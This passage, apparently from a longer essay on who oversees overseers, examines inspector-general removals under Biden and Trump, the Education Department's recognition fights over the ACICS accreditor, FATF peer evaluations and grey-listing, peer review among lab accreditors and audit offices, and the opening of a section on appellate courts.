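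The last argument has some force, because a published finding of misconduct can hurt someone's career even if the President never acts on it, and the accused has only ten days to answer the investigators' report. But the investigation lasted at least 18 months, counting from the first lawsuit, and Cuffari had time to respond to the draft.

The Daily Signal asks whether the Committee was singling out Trump's appointees. Gail Ennis, another Trump appointee, resigned as inspector general of the Social Security Administration in 2024. The watchdog group American Oversight cites reports that whistleblowers had faced retaliation and that Ennis had tried to obstruct an investigation by the Justice Department's inspector general. Two cases are too few to show bias. Ennis's departure suggests that an investigation can end an inspector general's tenure without anyone using the power of removal, but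 only if the inspector general is willing to resign.

House Oversight Democrats (2024) asked Biden to remove Cuffari the day after the Committee reported. Two months later, Government Executive (2024) found no sign that the White House would do so, and Cuffari was still in his post when Biden left office in January 2025. The Committee could only recommend action, and it had already done that.

### The dismissals of January 2025

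On January 24, 2025, four days into his second term, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, by most counts. Each got the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", according to an Associated Press report carried by TribLive. He dismissed all but two of the inspectors general at the cabinet departments, and Cuffari was one of the two who stayed.

Congress had tried to prevent something like this. A President already had to give Congress 30 days' notice before removing an inspector general, but in his first term Trump removed inspectors general while saying little more than that he had lost confidence in them. Law&Crime's *Federal judge says it's 'obvious' Trump broke the law* explains that Congress responded in 2022 by also requiring "detailed and case-specific reasons." This protects inspectors general less than for-cause removal would, because the President must state his reasons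 but can choose what they are.

Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued. The government argued that the President could remove them without showing cause and without waiting 30 days. On September 24, 2025, Judge Ana Reyes called it "obvious" that Trump had broken the Act, but she refused to reinstate them. To win an injunction, they had to show irreparable harm, and she ruled that missing 30 days of work did not qualify. If she had reinstated them, the President could have given notice and dismissed them again a month later. She did not decide whether they were owed back pay or whether the notice rule was constitutional.

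Her reasoning about the plaintiffs is hard to fault, but Congress had at least as much to lose as they did. Thirty days' notice gives legislators time to ask what a departing inspector general was investigating, and detailed reasons give them something to dispute. The Senate could also have acted without a judge by declining to confirm any replacements until the President explained the dismissals. Instead, it voted along party lines that summer to confirm Cheryl Mason to replace one of the plaintiffs as inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs.

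The lawsuit waited for the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which came in June 2026. In July, Reyes told both sides to prepare to ask for a final judgment, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. *Slaughter* helps the government's case, but requiring a President to give notice is much less restrictive than requiring cause for removal, so the notice rule may survive.

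### The Council loses its money

In September 2025, OMB told the Council that it would not release the Council's funds for the coming year. Tammy Hull, the acting chair, pointed out that the money was already in the Council's account (Agri-Pulse, *Federal inspector general websites go dark as watchdog agency loses funds*). Websites of inspectors general across the government went offline, and the Council said it would have to furlough 25 employees.

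An OMB spokesperson told MeriTalk that inspectors general had become "corrupt, partisan, and in some cases, have lied to the public" (*Trump Administration Halts Funding for Federal Watchdog Council*). If that was true, it was a poor reason to withhold the Council's funding, which also pays for the Integrity Committee that investigates inspectors general. Walkinshaw (2025), a member of Congress, objected that withholding the money threatened whistleblowers' ability to complain about inspectors general.

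Two Republican senators, Collins and Grassley (2025), asked OMB to reverse the decision. In November OMB released nearly $4.3 million, enough to fund the Council until January 30, 2026, according to Nextgov's *Trump administration resumes funding for inspectors general hub* (2025).

In March 2026 the members elected Mason, who ran unopposed, to chair the Council. Nextgov's *Inspector general group to be led by former Trump administration adviser* (2026) reports that before becoming an inspector general, she was a senior adviser to Doug Collins, the secretary whose department she now inspects. Her past does not prove that she will be lenient. But the President appoints many of the Council's voters, so a President who replaces enough of them can change who leads the Council without controlling the election.

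Mason took over the Council shortly before GAO published its criticisms of the Integrity Committee, and Congress may not give her time to act on them. In July, Republicans on the House Oversight Committee wrote that they were considering taking the job of investigating inspectors general away from the Council. Newhouse (2026), in *Inspector general group would be axed under new House GOP bill*, reported a proposal to abolish the Council. Supporters of the proposal cited GAO's findings. In September, a panel of the Council's former leaders recommended their own reforms (Newhouse, 2026, *Inspectors general are facing an identity crisis*). Mason is serving out her predecessor's term, which ends at the end of 2026.

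Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group critical of the dismissals, estimates that Trump's actions have reduced staff at the inspector general offices by about 12%.

### The President as the last overseer

Soskin also lost his job in the January dismissals, but he filed his brief in support of the government. He argues that inspectors general exercise broad executive power with little supervision from the agency head, so the President must be able to dismiss them, for the reasons Roberts gave in the PCAOB case. He thinks the legitimate basis for their independence is a tradition of Presidents keeping them on when the administration changes, and that they endanger that tradition if they appear to favor one administration's policies. He had also warned colleagues against giving investigative powers to the Council's committees, which do not answer to the President.

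Cuffari's case gives this argument some support. Someone has to be able to remove an inspector general who abuses the office. If the Integrity Committee could do it, an unelected panel could dismiss an official whom the President chose and the Senate confirmed, and the panel would need its own overseer. Giving the power to the President ends the chain of overseers with someone who answers to voters.

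But the President also runs the agencies that inspectors general inspect. This makes his power over them more worrying than his power over the PCAOB, whose inspectors examine private firms. An inspector general's report may embarrass the President's own appointees or a program he campaigned on. If he dismisses the inspector general who wrote it, he is much like a company that dismisses its auditor. Voters are supposed to restrain him, but they learn about waste and misconduct in his administration partly from inspectors general.

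The record of the last two Presidents gives little support to either view. A President who can remove inspectors general for any reason will not necessarily remove the bad ones. Biden kept an inspector general whom the Committee had found guilty of serious misconduct, and Trump dismissed 17 without citing a finding against any of them.

Congress could require the President to reply publicly, within a fixed time, whenever the Committee recommends removing an inspector general. The President would still be free to decide either way, but Biden would have had to explain why he kept Cuffari. In 2025, however, Trump ignored a similar duty to explain himself, so the requirement would do little unless senators were prepared to hold up nominations until they got an answer.

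## Recognition of college accreditors and the ACICS case

A President can dismiss an inspector general without much immediate harm to the public. The U.S. Department of Education has a harder choice when an accreditor fails, because thousands of students may lose their grants and loans if the Department withdraws the accreditor's recognition.

Accreditors, the first-tier overseers of American colleges, are private nonprofits that review a college's teaching, staff, facilities and finances. Colleges pay them membership dues (WVPE, *Trump proposed a 'secret weapon' to police colleges*, 2026), so accreditors have a conflict of interest much like that of rating agencies paid by issuers. The U.S. Department of Education, the second-tier overseer, recognizes accreditors. Students can generally use federal grants and loans only at colleges that a recognized accreditor has approved. This aid is worth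 more than $100 billion a year (U.S. Department of Education, *Accreditation, Innovation, and Modernization*, 2026).

Congress wanted accreditors to be independent of the government. The law requires them to have standards in ten areas, including student achievement, curricula and faculty, but each accreditor decides what a college must do to meet its standards.

### How the Department reviews an accreditor

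An accreditor must apply for renewed recognition at least every five years. Under eCFR's *Title 34* (2024), recognition means that the accreditor complies with the Department's criteria and is "effective in its application of those criteria", so an accreditor that never enforces its rules should fail, even if the rules are excellent.

*The Department's Recognition of the Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools* (2021), by the U.S. Department of Education's Office of Inspector General, describes the steps for recognizing an accreditor. A new accreditor must supply evidence on more than 90 criteria. An accreditor seeking renewal may have to supply evidence on as few as 22 and can attest that it has made no changes that would violate the others. The Department's career staff write a draft report, give the accreditor 30 days to respond, and then make a recommendation.

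The case next goes to a public meeting of the National Advisory Committee on Institutional Quality and Integrity (NACIQI), where the accreditor, the staff and members of the public can speak. The Department, the House and the Senate each appoint six of its 18 members. NACIQI makes its own recommendation, and a senior official designated by the Secretary of Education decides within 90 days. The accreditor can appeal to the Secretary and then go to federal court.

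This review is much more open than a PCAOB inspection, but it mostly examines process. When one accreditor applied for renewal in 2016, the staff read its application and the complaints against it, and watched it meet about one college. Staff can learn a lot about an accreditor's procedures this way, but rather little about whether the colleges it approves are good.

### Corinthian and ITT

The Department first recognized the accreditor, the Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools (ACICS), in 1956. ACICS mainly oversaw for-profit colleges and had approved about 240 institutions by 2016, according to Truth in Advertising's *Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools*.

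The colleges ACICS accredited included those in two large chains, Corinthian Colleges and ITT Technical Institute. BestColleges' *Education Dept. Drops Embattled College Accreditor ACICS* recounts that both kept their accreditation despite widespread findings of fraud and very low graduation rates. Corinthian closed in 2015 and ITT in September 2016.

Many of the accusations against ACICS colleges concerned job placement rates, the share of graduates who find work in their field. A college calculates its own rate, reports it to the accreditor and may use it in advertisements, so it has a reason to inflate the number. Several state attorneys general accused colleges of doing so. ACICS had relied heavily on figures from the colleges it was judging, like the rating agencies that did not verify borrowers' incomes.

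The Department had also missed the problem, or at least had not acted on it. In 2011 it told ACICS to report on its compliance with 14 criteria. Two years later it accepted the report as showing full compliance and renewed ACICS's recognition for three years.

### The unread evidence

When ACICS applied again in January 2016, the staff asked it two sets of questions, one about colleges under investigation, including Corinthian and ITT, and the other about particular criteria. The staff allowed an extra 45 days for the second set but finished a draft recommending against renewal before those answers arrived, according to the U.S. Department of Education (2021).

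In their final report in June, the staff listed 21 criteria that ACICS had failed and concluded that it had often known about misconduct at its colleges without properly addressing it. "These were not narrow misses," an official told reporters, according to AlterNet (2016). NACIQI voted 10 to 3 to withdraw recognition, the senior official agreed in September, and Secretary John King upheld the decision in December.

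But the Department had not considered ACICS's second set of answers and supporting evidence, which ran to tens of thousands of pages. The U.S. Department of Education Office of Inspector General found that senior officials under King had gone ahead after staff warned them there would not be enough time to read the material. ACICS sued. In March 2018 a federal judge ruled that the Department had broken the law by ignoring relevant evidence, and sent the case back to the Secretary without ruling that ACICS had met the criteria.

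The officials had understandable reasons to hurry, and the staff believed the law did not let them postpone the case. But waiting for NACIQI's next meeting would probably have delayed the case by about six months. Instead, ACICS kept or regained its recognition for most of the next six years.

### A different Secretary

Betsy DeVos, President Trump's Secretary of Education, restored ACICS's recognition in April 2018, backdated it to December 2016, and asked a new senior official to review the evidence. In the U.S. Department of Education's *Corrected Senior Department Official's Response to ACICS* (2018), the official concluded that ACICS now met 19 of the 21 criteria. DeVos accepted this conclusion in November and gave ACICS 12 months to meet the other two, which concerned the competence of its representatives and conflicts of interest.

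The official had evidence that King had not considered, including some about reforms ACICS had made since 2016. But the additional evidence cannot fully explain why they reached different conclusions, because the official also thought that ACICS had probably met many of the criteria when King ruled against it.

The two administrations mainly disagreed about how to judge ACICS's recent reforms. King's officials acknowledged that ACICS had rewritten many of its policies, but wanted proof that the new ones worked, which ACICS could not yet provide. DeVos's official replied that the regulations call only for "available" evidence, and that an accreditor should not fail because it has not needed to use a policy. A new accreditor could apply after approving a single college, so it could not have tested most of its rules.

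That argument is good for a new accreditor but much weaker for ACICS. If an accreditor has overlooked fraud for years, people have reason to doubt its new policies until it uses them to catch a problem. The counterargument is that nobody could reform an accreditor if its past counted against it indefinitely, and the regulations allow the Department to give a failing accreditor up to 12 months to improve.

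The rules did little to settle this. The Inspector General's office examined six of the 2018 findings and concluded that the evidence cited supported all six. It also noted that the regulations generally do not specify how much evidence an accreditor needs, and that reviewers had been inconsistent, so one might accept a single document where another would want several. Under such loose criteria, a conscientious official could probably have defended either verdict, so the result depended a great deal on who decided.

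The 2018 review also had fewer checks on that person. Neither the career staff nor NACIQI took part, which the court's order permitted. The staff had just drafted a 244-page report on a separate application from ACICS, and found that ACICS failed to meet nearly 60 federal regulations, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education's *Education Dept. Report Says No to a For-Profit Accreditor* (2018). The senior official set the draft aside because the restoration had made that application irrelevant and ACICS had not had a chance to correct any errors. These were fair reasons not to treat the draft as proof, but DeVos could have let ACICS respond to the staff and then asked NACIQI for its view.

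DeVos's official said the evidence the Department left unread in 2016 was a strong sign that it had decided the outcome in advance. Democrats had similar suspicions about the 2018 review. Senator Patty Murray and Representative Bobby Scott questioned how thorough it was and whether ACICS had the support it claimed from other accreditors, according to Education Dive's *Ed Dept. watchdog to review ACICS approval*. The senior official had already had to correct the passage about the accreditors' letters of support.

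### A university without students

In February 2020 two USA Today reporters wrote that they could find no evidence of students or faculty at Reagan National University, which ACICS had accredited. The Department opened an inquiry nine days later.

The staff eventually concluded that ACICS's site visits had not gathered enough information to determine whether the university met ACICS's own standards. The case is damaging because noticing whether a university has any students takes little judgment, whereas reasonable people can disagree about how many documents prove that a policy is effective. The reporters had in effect done a back-check on one of ACICS's approvals, which nothing in the Department's five-year cycle required anyone to do.

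By January 2021 the staff had completed four inquiries into ACICS and found 12 failures on seven criteria. They sent ACICS the final reports two days after President Biden took office, but the inquiries had begun under DeVos. NACIQI again recommended withdrawing recognition. Jordan Matsudaira, the new senior official, withdrew it in June 2021, and Deputy Secretary Cindy Marten rejected ACICS's appeal on August 19, 2022. She wrote that a continuing failure on one criterion was enough to justify the withdrawal (Ferguson, 2022).

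ACICS maintained to the end that it had been in substantial compliance with "any objective, consistent, and reasonable interpretation" of the criteria (ACICS, 2022). In 2021, it told its members that it had spent five years on significant reforms. In its appeal, it cited the Inspector General's criticism of the Department's staff for applying their standards inconsistently.

ACICS had a point about the staff, because the Department had ignored its evidence once and never told it clearly how much evidence would be enough. ACICS could also say that few other accreditors had tried to verify job placements, and that this meant calling former students who often did not want to talk. But vague criteria are a poor excuse for failures as basic as those at Reagan National, and ACICS had had time since 2018 to fix the two problems that even a sympathetic Secretary had identified.

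### A penalty that falls on the wrong people

Withdrawing recognition punishes an accreditor through its colleges, which lose access to federal aid, however well they teach, unless they find another accreditor within 18 months. During that period, ACICS colleges could enroll new students only if those students could finish before the deadline, according to Inside Higher Ed.

The effects go beyond student aid. States may require accreditation before they let a college operate or a graduate practice a profession. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, degrees that ACICS colleges awarded after the date of Marten's decision did not count as accredited U.S. degrees for immigration purposes.

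In 2016 the students and colleges at risk were a good reason for caution. By 2022 most of the colleges had gone:

| Time | Colleges accredited by ACICS | What was at stake |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | About 240 | Access to billions of dollars in aid |
| 2017–18 | 97 | $930 million in aid |
| August 2022 | 27 | 3,800 students |

The last row is the Department's count. When ACICS announced in September 2022 that it would dissolve, it counted 44 institutions with 67 campuses. By either count, few colleges were left to be affected when the Department finally imposed the penalty.

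Ogletree Deakins attributes some of the decline in membership to uncertainty about whether ACICS would keep its recognition. So the threat of losing it had some effect even while ACICS was winning in court. But this threat is a crude way to discipline an accreditor, because the colleges that can leave most easily are probably the better ones, which other accreditors are glad to accept.

A severe penalty also deters less if people doubt that the Department will impose it, and an accreditor with hundreds of colleges may reasonably expect another chance. The Department therefore needs penalties that don't hurt current students, and it used one on October 21, 2026. It found that the Council on Occupational Education failed 21 criteria, the same number ACICS failed in 2016, and that the National Accrediting Commission of Career Arts and Sciences failed 17. Both kept their recognition but may not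 accredit new colleges for 12 months, according to Duane Morris' *Department Of Education Tightens Oversight Of Three Large Accrediting Agencies* (2026). The National Accrediting Commission had roughly 300 applications waiting.

This penalty looks like a clear improvement, because it stops the accreditor from growing and collecting new dues while students at the colleges it already accredits keep their aid. But if either accreditor fails to improve within the year, the Department will again have to decide whether to cut off aid at its colleges.

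### The new rules of 2026

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on accreditation. It called for new accreditors, an end to policies supporting diversity, and more attention to "intellectual diversity", according to the American Council on Education's *Negotiators Pass Draft Rules to Overhaul College Accreditation* (2026). The Department negotiated new regulations with representatives of higher education in the spring of 2026, proposed them in August and published the final version on October 30. They take effect on July 1, 2027.

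Some of the changes make it easier to start an accreditor or leave one. A new accreditor will no longer need two years of experience before applying for recognition, as Duane Morris' *Competition, Quality And Control* (2026) explains, and a college will no longer need the Department's approval before it changes accreditors. Accreditors will also have to examine each program's results, including graduation, employment and earnings compared with cost, although they can still set their own passing marks. They must also consider a college's policies on academic freedom and intellectual diversity.

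Nicholas Kent, the Under Secretary in charge of the changes, says that accreditors have acted as a "cartel" that protects its own interests. ACICS is a fair example of what can happen when an accreditor paid by colleges decides who gets taxpayer-funded aid. Accreditors have also faced little competition. The Department has recognized only four new accreditors with control over federal aid since 1999, according to Insight Into Academia's *ED Continues Push to Break Up Accreditation 'Monopolies'*.

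But more competition will not necessarily make accreditors stricter, because colleges choose their accreditors. In 2022 Antoinette Flores, then an adviser at the Department, warned in *Postsecondary Accreditation Cannot Become a Race to the Bottom* of colleges shopping for lenient accreditors. The new rules still forbid a college to switch accreditors to avoid enforcement, but the Department will no longer review the college's reasons before it starts switching. In its proposal, the Department said it had predicted in 2019 that colleges with poor results could find more lenient accreditors under an earlier reform, but that few colleges had switched. That is mildly reassuring, although the new rules make switching easier than it was then.

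The other objection, a political one, is that the government could now use accreditors to tell colleges what balance of opinions they should have, as Bob Shireman, an education official under President Obama, told WVPE. The Department denies this, saying that an accreditor will not be out of compliance merely for lacking a formal policy on intellectual diversity, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Final accreditation rule sets the stage for system overhaul*. Yet IBTimes UK's *Trump's 'Secret Weapon' Against Colleges Goes Live in July* (2026) quotes Flores, now at the Council for Higher Education Accreditation, as saying that some accreditors are "kind of guessing in the dark" about what the Department expects.

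Their uncertainty matters because Kent is also the senior official who decides on recognition. An accreditor that does not know what he wants may demand more of its colleges than the rule requires, to be safe. A later administration could use the same vague language to press for something else.

The requirement to look at earnings is easier to defend because accreditors can use government wage records, which a college cannot inflate as easily as its own placement rate. If ACICS had compared colleges' claims with such records, it might have found the false ones years before the attorneys general did. The records would also have made it harder for an official to interpret the same numbers as a failure under one President and a success under the next. No comparable record exists for intellectual diversity, so accreditors will have to rely on the Department's opinion of what is enough.

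## Regulators that evaluate one another

The Department of Education can discipline a college accreditor because Congress gave it control over student aid. Nobody has similar authority over national governments, so governments that want to know whether others are keeping an agreement generally have to inspect one another, like the circle of guards Hurwicz described.

The G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) to set common standards against money laundering, the practice of disguising where criminal money came from. Its network now covers more than 200 jurisdictions, according to FATF (2026). Lax banks in one country are a problem for others, because criminals abroad can hide money in them. FATF relies on members' evaluations of one another and on a public list of countries with serious weaknesses. It cannot fine a government or rewrite its laws.

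### How an evaluation works

A "mutual evaluation" gives a country separate grades for technical compliance and effectiveness. The compliance grades show whether it has the laws and institutions that FATF's 40 recommendations call for. The effectiveness grades show whether those laws and institutions work, judged against 11 outcomes (MemberCheck's *FATF Mutual Evaluations* gives both counts). A country with an excellent law against money laundering can still get poor grades for effectiveness if it never prosecutes anyone.

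FATF's procedures call for a team of five or six assessors, including experts in law, finance and policing, drawn mainly from other members. FATF's president confirms the team, normally at least seven months before it visits the country under review. Unlike an accounting firm under the old peer review system, the country does not pick its own reviewers.

A country under review has to show that its system works, so it supplies most of the evidence itself. FATF also asks other governments about working with the country on investigations. They are a useful independent source because they can report problems the country may not volunteer, such as a year's wait for bank records. The country can see and answer these comments, which is fair but may lead other governments to soften their criticism.

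After the visit, the assessors draft a report, the country comments, and the assessors write a second draft. Three reviewers, none of them from the assessors' countries, check its quality and its consistency with earlier reports. The assessors and the country then meet to try to resolve their disagreements. Any that remain go to the plenary, the meeting of all FATF's members, which debates the report and adopts it. FATF publishes the report after a final quality check.

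Mutual evaluation stops working if members leave the evaluating to others. FATF therefore sets a minimum number of experts that each member must supply for the current round, and it will charge members that have supplied too few by June 2031. It also plans to finish the round in six years, whereas earlier rounds took about ten on average.

Two countries would find it hard to trade lenient assessments directly. If FATF had 40 members and drew six assessors at random from six different countries, the chance that country B would supply one of country A's assessors, after A had assessed B, would be 6 in 39, or about 15%. Trading favors is easier in the plenary, where every member can speak on every report.

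FATF's leaders also come from the countries it evaluates. The plenary adopted Mexico's evaluation in October 2026. FATF's president confirms the assessors, and on the normal timetable this would have happened while Elisa de Anda Madrazo of Mexico held that office. This is not evidence that she favored her country, and she may have left the decision to someone else. But a body made up only of equals cannot easily hand such a decision to an outsider.

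### The grey list

According to FATF (2022), a country has three years after its evaluation to correct its deficiencies. If it fails, it faces further measures, which can include public criticism. FATF may place countries with the most serious weaknesses on its "grey list", formally called "jurisdictions under increased monitoring".

Uganda's financial intelligence agency, FIA (2025), describes how FATF adds countries to its list and removes them. A country first gets a year under observation. If it still has serious weaknesses, FATF consults it on an action plan, the government commits to it, and FATF lists the country. The country then reports regularly to a regional group of reviewers. Once it has carried out the plan, assessors visit to confirm this, and the plenary decides by consensus whether to remove the country from the list.

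FATF put Côte d'Ivoire on its grey list in October 2024. The country's plan included work on bank supervision, information about who owns companies, and prosecutions. In June 2026 FATF judged the plan substantially complete and approved a visit, and it removed the country from the list that October, as allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026) reports.

Grey-listing puts pressure on a country mainly through banks, which their own regulators can penalize for handling criminal money. U.S. banks, for example, must consider a foreign bank's home country when they assess the risk of dealing with it. Grey-listing does not formally restrict any transaction, and National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) points out that it does not by itself require extra checks on every customer connected to the country. But a bank may decide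 that a small foreign client is no longer worth the cost of checking.

### What listing costs a country

*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an IMF working paper, estimates how much foreign money countries lose when FATF puts them on its gray list. It uses quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 on 89 mostly emerging and developing countries. Gaps in the data reduce the main analysis to 81 countries, 28 of which had been on the list.

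The difficulty is that investors may be leaving a listed country for some other reason, such as a recession. Kida and Paetzold had 2,842 variables that might capture such reasons, far too many for an ordinary regression. They used lasso, a machine-learning method that keeps the variables that best predict an outcome and drops the rest. They ran it once to find variables that predicted capital inflows and again to find those that predicted listing. Every variable chosen in either run then went into an ordinary regression:

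inflow = α × listed + chosen variables + the country's usual level + error

Here α is the effect of listing. The second run is important because a variable that predicts inflows only weakly can still distort the estimate of α if it strongly predicts which countries FATF lists.

They estimate that listing reduces capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.6% to 10.5%. This is quarterly GDP, so the reduction is about 1.9% of a year's output for each quarter affected. The interval is for the average effect, and a particular country could lose much more or nothing.

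However, Kida and Paetzold counted a country as "listed" from three quarters before the announcement to three quarters after it. Some of the 7.6% decline therefore came before FATF listed the country. When they narrowed the window to one quarter on each side, the estimate fell to 4.8%. Investors may have expected the listing, or the country may have had other problems that the study's variables did not cover.

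*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) tried to isolate the effect of the listing itself and found a smaller one. Inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, and the drop at publication was 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Some earlier studies had found little or no effect. Listing probably costs countries money, but the IMF figure may be several times too high for the effect of the announcement alone.

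Lagarda and Verastegui found that inflows recovered only 40% to 70% of the loss after a country left the list, probably because banks rebuild relationships more slowly than they end them.

None of this shows that listing reduces money laundering, as Lagarda and Verastegui acknowledge. Launderers hide what they do, so there is no reliable total of laundered money to compare with a country's grades. Kida and Paetzold found a slight rise in flows left unexplained in official statistics, which suggests that listing had pushed some money into informal channels, where it is harder to trace.

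### Bargaining, paperwork and power

FATF's grades are partly negotiated. Under its procedures, the country and the assessors should gradually narrow their disagreements before the plenary. FATF (2022) includes a standard sentence for use when FATF sends a summary of the evaluation to the IMF or the World Bank, stating that FATF and the country have agreed on the views in the summary. Kida and Paetzold describe listing decisions as open to debate and repeated extensions.

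Some negotiation is reasonable, since assessors who spend a short time in a country will make mistakes. But the discussions and drafts are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether a grade rose because the country produced better evidence or because it had influential allies. PCAOB inspections have the same problem.

Another weakness is that a government can pass a law more easily than it can catch launderers. Lagarda and Verastegui cite researchers who argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance, with real economic costs. FATF added effectiveness grades to deal with this kind of problem, and good ones do seem harder to earn. In the world's least developed countries, assessors rated 84% of outcomes as having low effectiveness, according to FATF's president in The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*.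 But judging effectiveness requires more discretion than checking whether a law exists, so it gives the country more to bargain over.

Critics also say FATF is harder on weak countries than on powerful ones. Business Standard's *FATF adds Kuwait, Papua New Guinea to increased monitoring list* (2026) names the 22 jurisdictions on the grey list that February. By the end of October, two had been added and six removed, leaving 18. None of FATF's 15 founding countries was among the 18, though the British Virgin Islands, a UK territory, was.

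This does not prove bias, because poor countries often do have weaker controls. Rich countries have been listed too, including Kuwait, which was on the list in October, and Monaco, which had just left it. FATF has tried to correct the imbalance. Over a third of the least developed countries have been on the list at some point, and in June 2024 FATF changed its criteria to give priority to higher-income countries, according to IFC Review's *A United Front*. But when members revised the procedures in 2022, they rejected a proposal to lower the threshold for closer scrutiny, a change that might have put some major economies on the list.

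Even if two countries received the same grades, the consequences could differ. A bank can stop dealing with South Sudan at little cost, but hardly any international bank could stop dealing with New York. The plenary adopted the evaluation of the United States in October 2026 and planned to publish it in December (ABC Color's *Mónaco, Bulgaria, Costa de Marfil y RD del Congo salen* (2026)). If the grades are harsh, that will be some evidence that members can criticize a powerful state, but not that banks would punish one.

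### Laboratories and foreign markets

National accreditation bodies also evaluate one another, which helps manufacturers sell abroad. (These bodies are unrelated to the accreditors of American colleges.) Suppose a laboratory in Brazil certifies that a toy contains no lead. A German importer can't easily tell whether the laboratory is competent, so a national accreditation body assesses the laboratory. The importer then needs some assurance that the accreditation body is competent too.

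That assurance comes from other accreditation bodies. *Peer Evaluators*, from IAAC, the regional group for the Americas, explains that evaluators read the body's documents, examine how it reaches decisions, and watch its staff assess a laboratory or other client. Watching the work is better than reading about it, although people tend to be more careful when watched. Experts from the same pool also evaluate the regional groups that organize these evaluations, so oversight at the top is circular.

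An accreditation body that passes can join an agreement under which other countries accept the results of the laboratories it accredits, without reassessing those laboratories. UKAS, the British accreditation body, calls this "accredited once, accepted everywhere". Until recently there were two such agreements, both dating from 2000. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) ran one, mainly for laboratories and inspectors, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran the other, mainly for firms that certify companies' management systems.

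Members of the two organizations voted in 2019 to merge, and their successor began operating on January 1, 2026 (ANAB, *The Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*). The merger did not add an outside overseer. IAF (2026) told members that the regional groups would keep supporting peer evaluations against the same international standard.

Access to foreign markets keeps these bodies disciplined, because one that lost its recognition would have much less to offer an exporter's laboratory. But mutual recognition also tempts bodies to be lax, since importers treat every member's approval as equally good. A lax body can attract laboratories that want an easy assessment while relying on the reputation of stricter members. Those members have a reason to expose it, especially if they are losing customers to it.

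Laboratory accreditation is easier to check than controls on money laundering because an importer can have a toy tested again. A few repeated tests can reveal a bad laboratory, and several bad laboratories with the same accreditor would be good evidence against the accreditor.

### Audit offices and their foreign colleagues

National audit offices have a similar problem, because they audit the rest of the government and few domestic bodies could credibly audit them. Many have their counterparts abroad review them. Under the *Peer Review Guidelines* (2025) published by INTOSAI, their international association, the parties agree on terms in a memorandum of understanding before the work begins.

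Other auditors review GAO, the audit office of Congress, every three years. A private accounting firm used to review its financial audits separately, but since 2010 foreign audit offices have reviewed both those audits and its studies of how well federal programs perform (GAO's *Peer Review*). In 2017 reviewers from Denmark, Finland, New Zealand and the United Kingdom read a sample of its reports, held interviews and focus groups, and made three site visits. They concluded that GAO had a suitable system of quality control and was following it. The 2023 review, led by Norway with Canada, New Zealand and Sweden, gave GAO the top rating and praised six of its practices (GAO's *International Peer Review of the Performance and Financial Audit Practices*).

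Foreign auditors have no stake in which American party a report embarrasses, and GAO cannot threaten their budgets or careers. But they also have little to lose if GAO's work is poor, and they may want a favorable review when their own turn comes. The pool of reviewers is also fairly small. Canada, Norway and Sweden had all taken part in a 2005 review of GAO. GAO may deserve its good results, but two clean opinions from friendly colleagues are only modest evidence that it does.

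Congress probably does more to keep GAO careful. It requested or required about 95% of the 697 reports that GAO issued in 2016, so most reports had at least one interested reader. Any agency that a report criticized was also motivated to look for mistakes in it.

### When a circle works

Peers have some reason to be strict with one another if they suffer from one another's failures, but often not enough. Suppose one country's lax controls do 2 units of harm to each of 39 others. A strict report would end the harm, but the six countries that supplied the assessors would each lose 5 units in damaged relations. Each of the six is therefore better off being lenient, even though a strict report would prevent 78 units of harm and cause only 30. Leniency also becomes more attractive as it spreads, because a strict reviewer makes enemies and may still be outvoted.

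Published reports help because people with no reason to favor the country under review can act on them. A bank that avoids a listed country is protecting itself, whatever its own government thinks of that country. FATF needs banks for this reason, and the agreements among accreditation bodies similarly need importers who care whether a certificate is true.

But outsiders can correct lenient peer evaluations only if they have information of their own. If banks rely on FATF's grades, a generous grade will mislead them much as AAA ratings misled investors. Importers are in a better position because they can repeat a test.

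Shared blind spots are harder to fix than leniency, since honest and strict reviewers can have them too. FATF requires its assessors to take a training course and judge every country by the same methodology. This makes grades more consistent, but if the methodology neglects some kind of crime, an assessor from another country will probably neglect it too. RUSI's *The FATF Gains Momentum in Breaking Africa's Cycle of Grey Listing* notes that the threats many African countries face, such as trafficking in gold and wildlife, differ from those facing FATF's mostly developed members. A team with more people who had investigated those crimes would be more likely to notice what the standards leave out.

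FATF could make leniency easier to detect by publishing the assessors' draft grades alongside the ones the plenary adopts, with reasons for each change. Researchers could then test whether powerful countries gain more from the negotiations than weak ones. Countries might fight harder over the drafts, but it would be more difficult for them to win a better grade without justifying it.

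## Courts of last resort

A higher court can overrule a lower one without its agreement, whereas governments that evaluate one another have to negotiate when they disagree about a grade, because nobody above them can settle it. But courts have only a few levels, and the last court's decision stands even if it is wrong.

### How a case ends

In US federal courts, a trial court decides what happened and applies the law. The loser can generally appeal to a court of appeals, and whoever loses there can ask the Supreme Court to take the case. Most states also have three levels of courts, and the Supreme Court can review their decisions on questions of federal law.

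Appeals judges mostly accept the trial court's findings of fact and concentrate on the law, because they read a transcript, whereas the trial judge or jury watched the witnesses testify. Federal appeals judges normally overturn a trial judge's finding of fact only if it is "clearly erroneous".

Deadlines end many other disputes. The loser in a lower court has 90 days to petition the Supreme Court, according to Ballotpedia's *SCOTUS case reversal rates*. Once the last deadline passes or the last appeal fails, the parties generally cannot sue each other again over the same dispute, even if judges later adopt the losing legal argument.

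The Supreme Court also chooses nearly all of its cases, and four of the nine justices must vote to hear one. If fewer than four do, the lower court's decision stands, but declining the case does not endorse that decision. The Federal Judicial Center's *Brown v. Allen*, a history of a 1953 case, notes that the Court might turn down a case that raises no major constitutional issue even if most justices think the lower court got it wrong.

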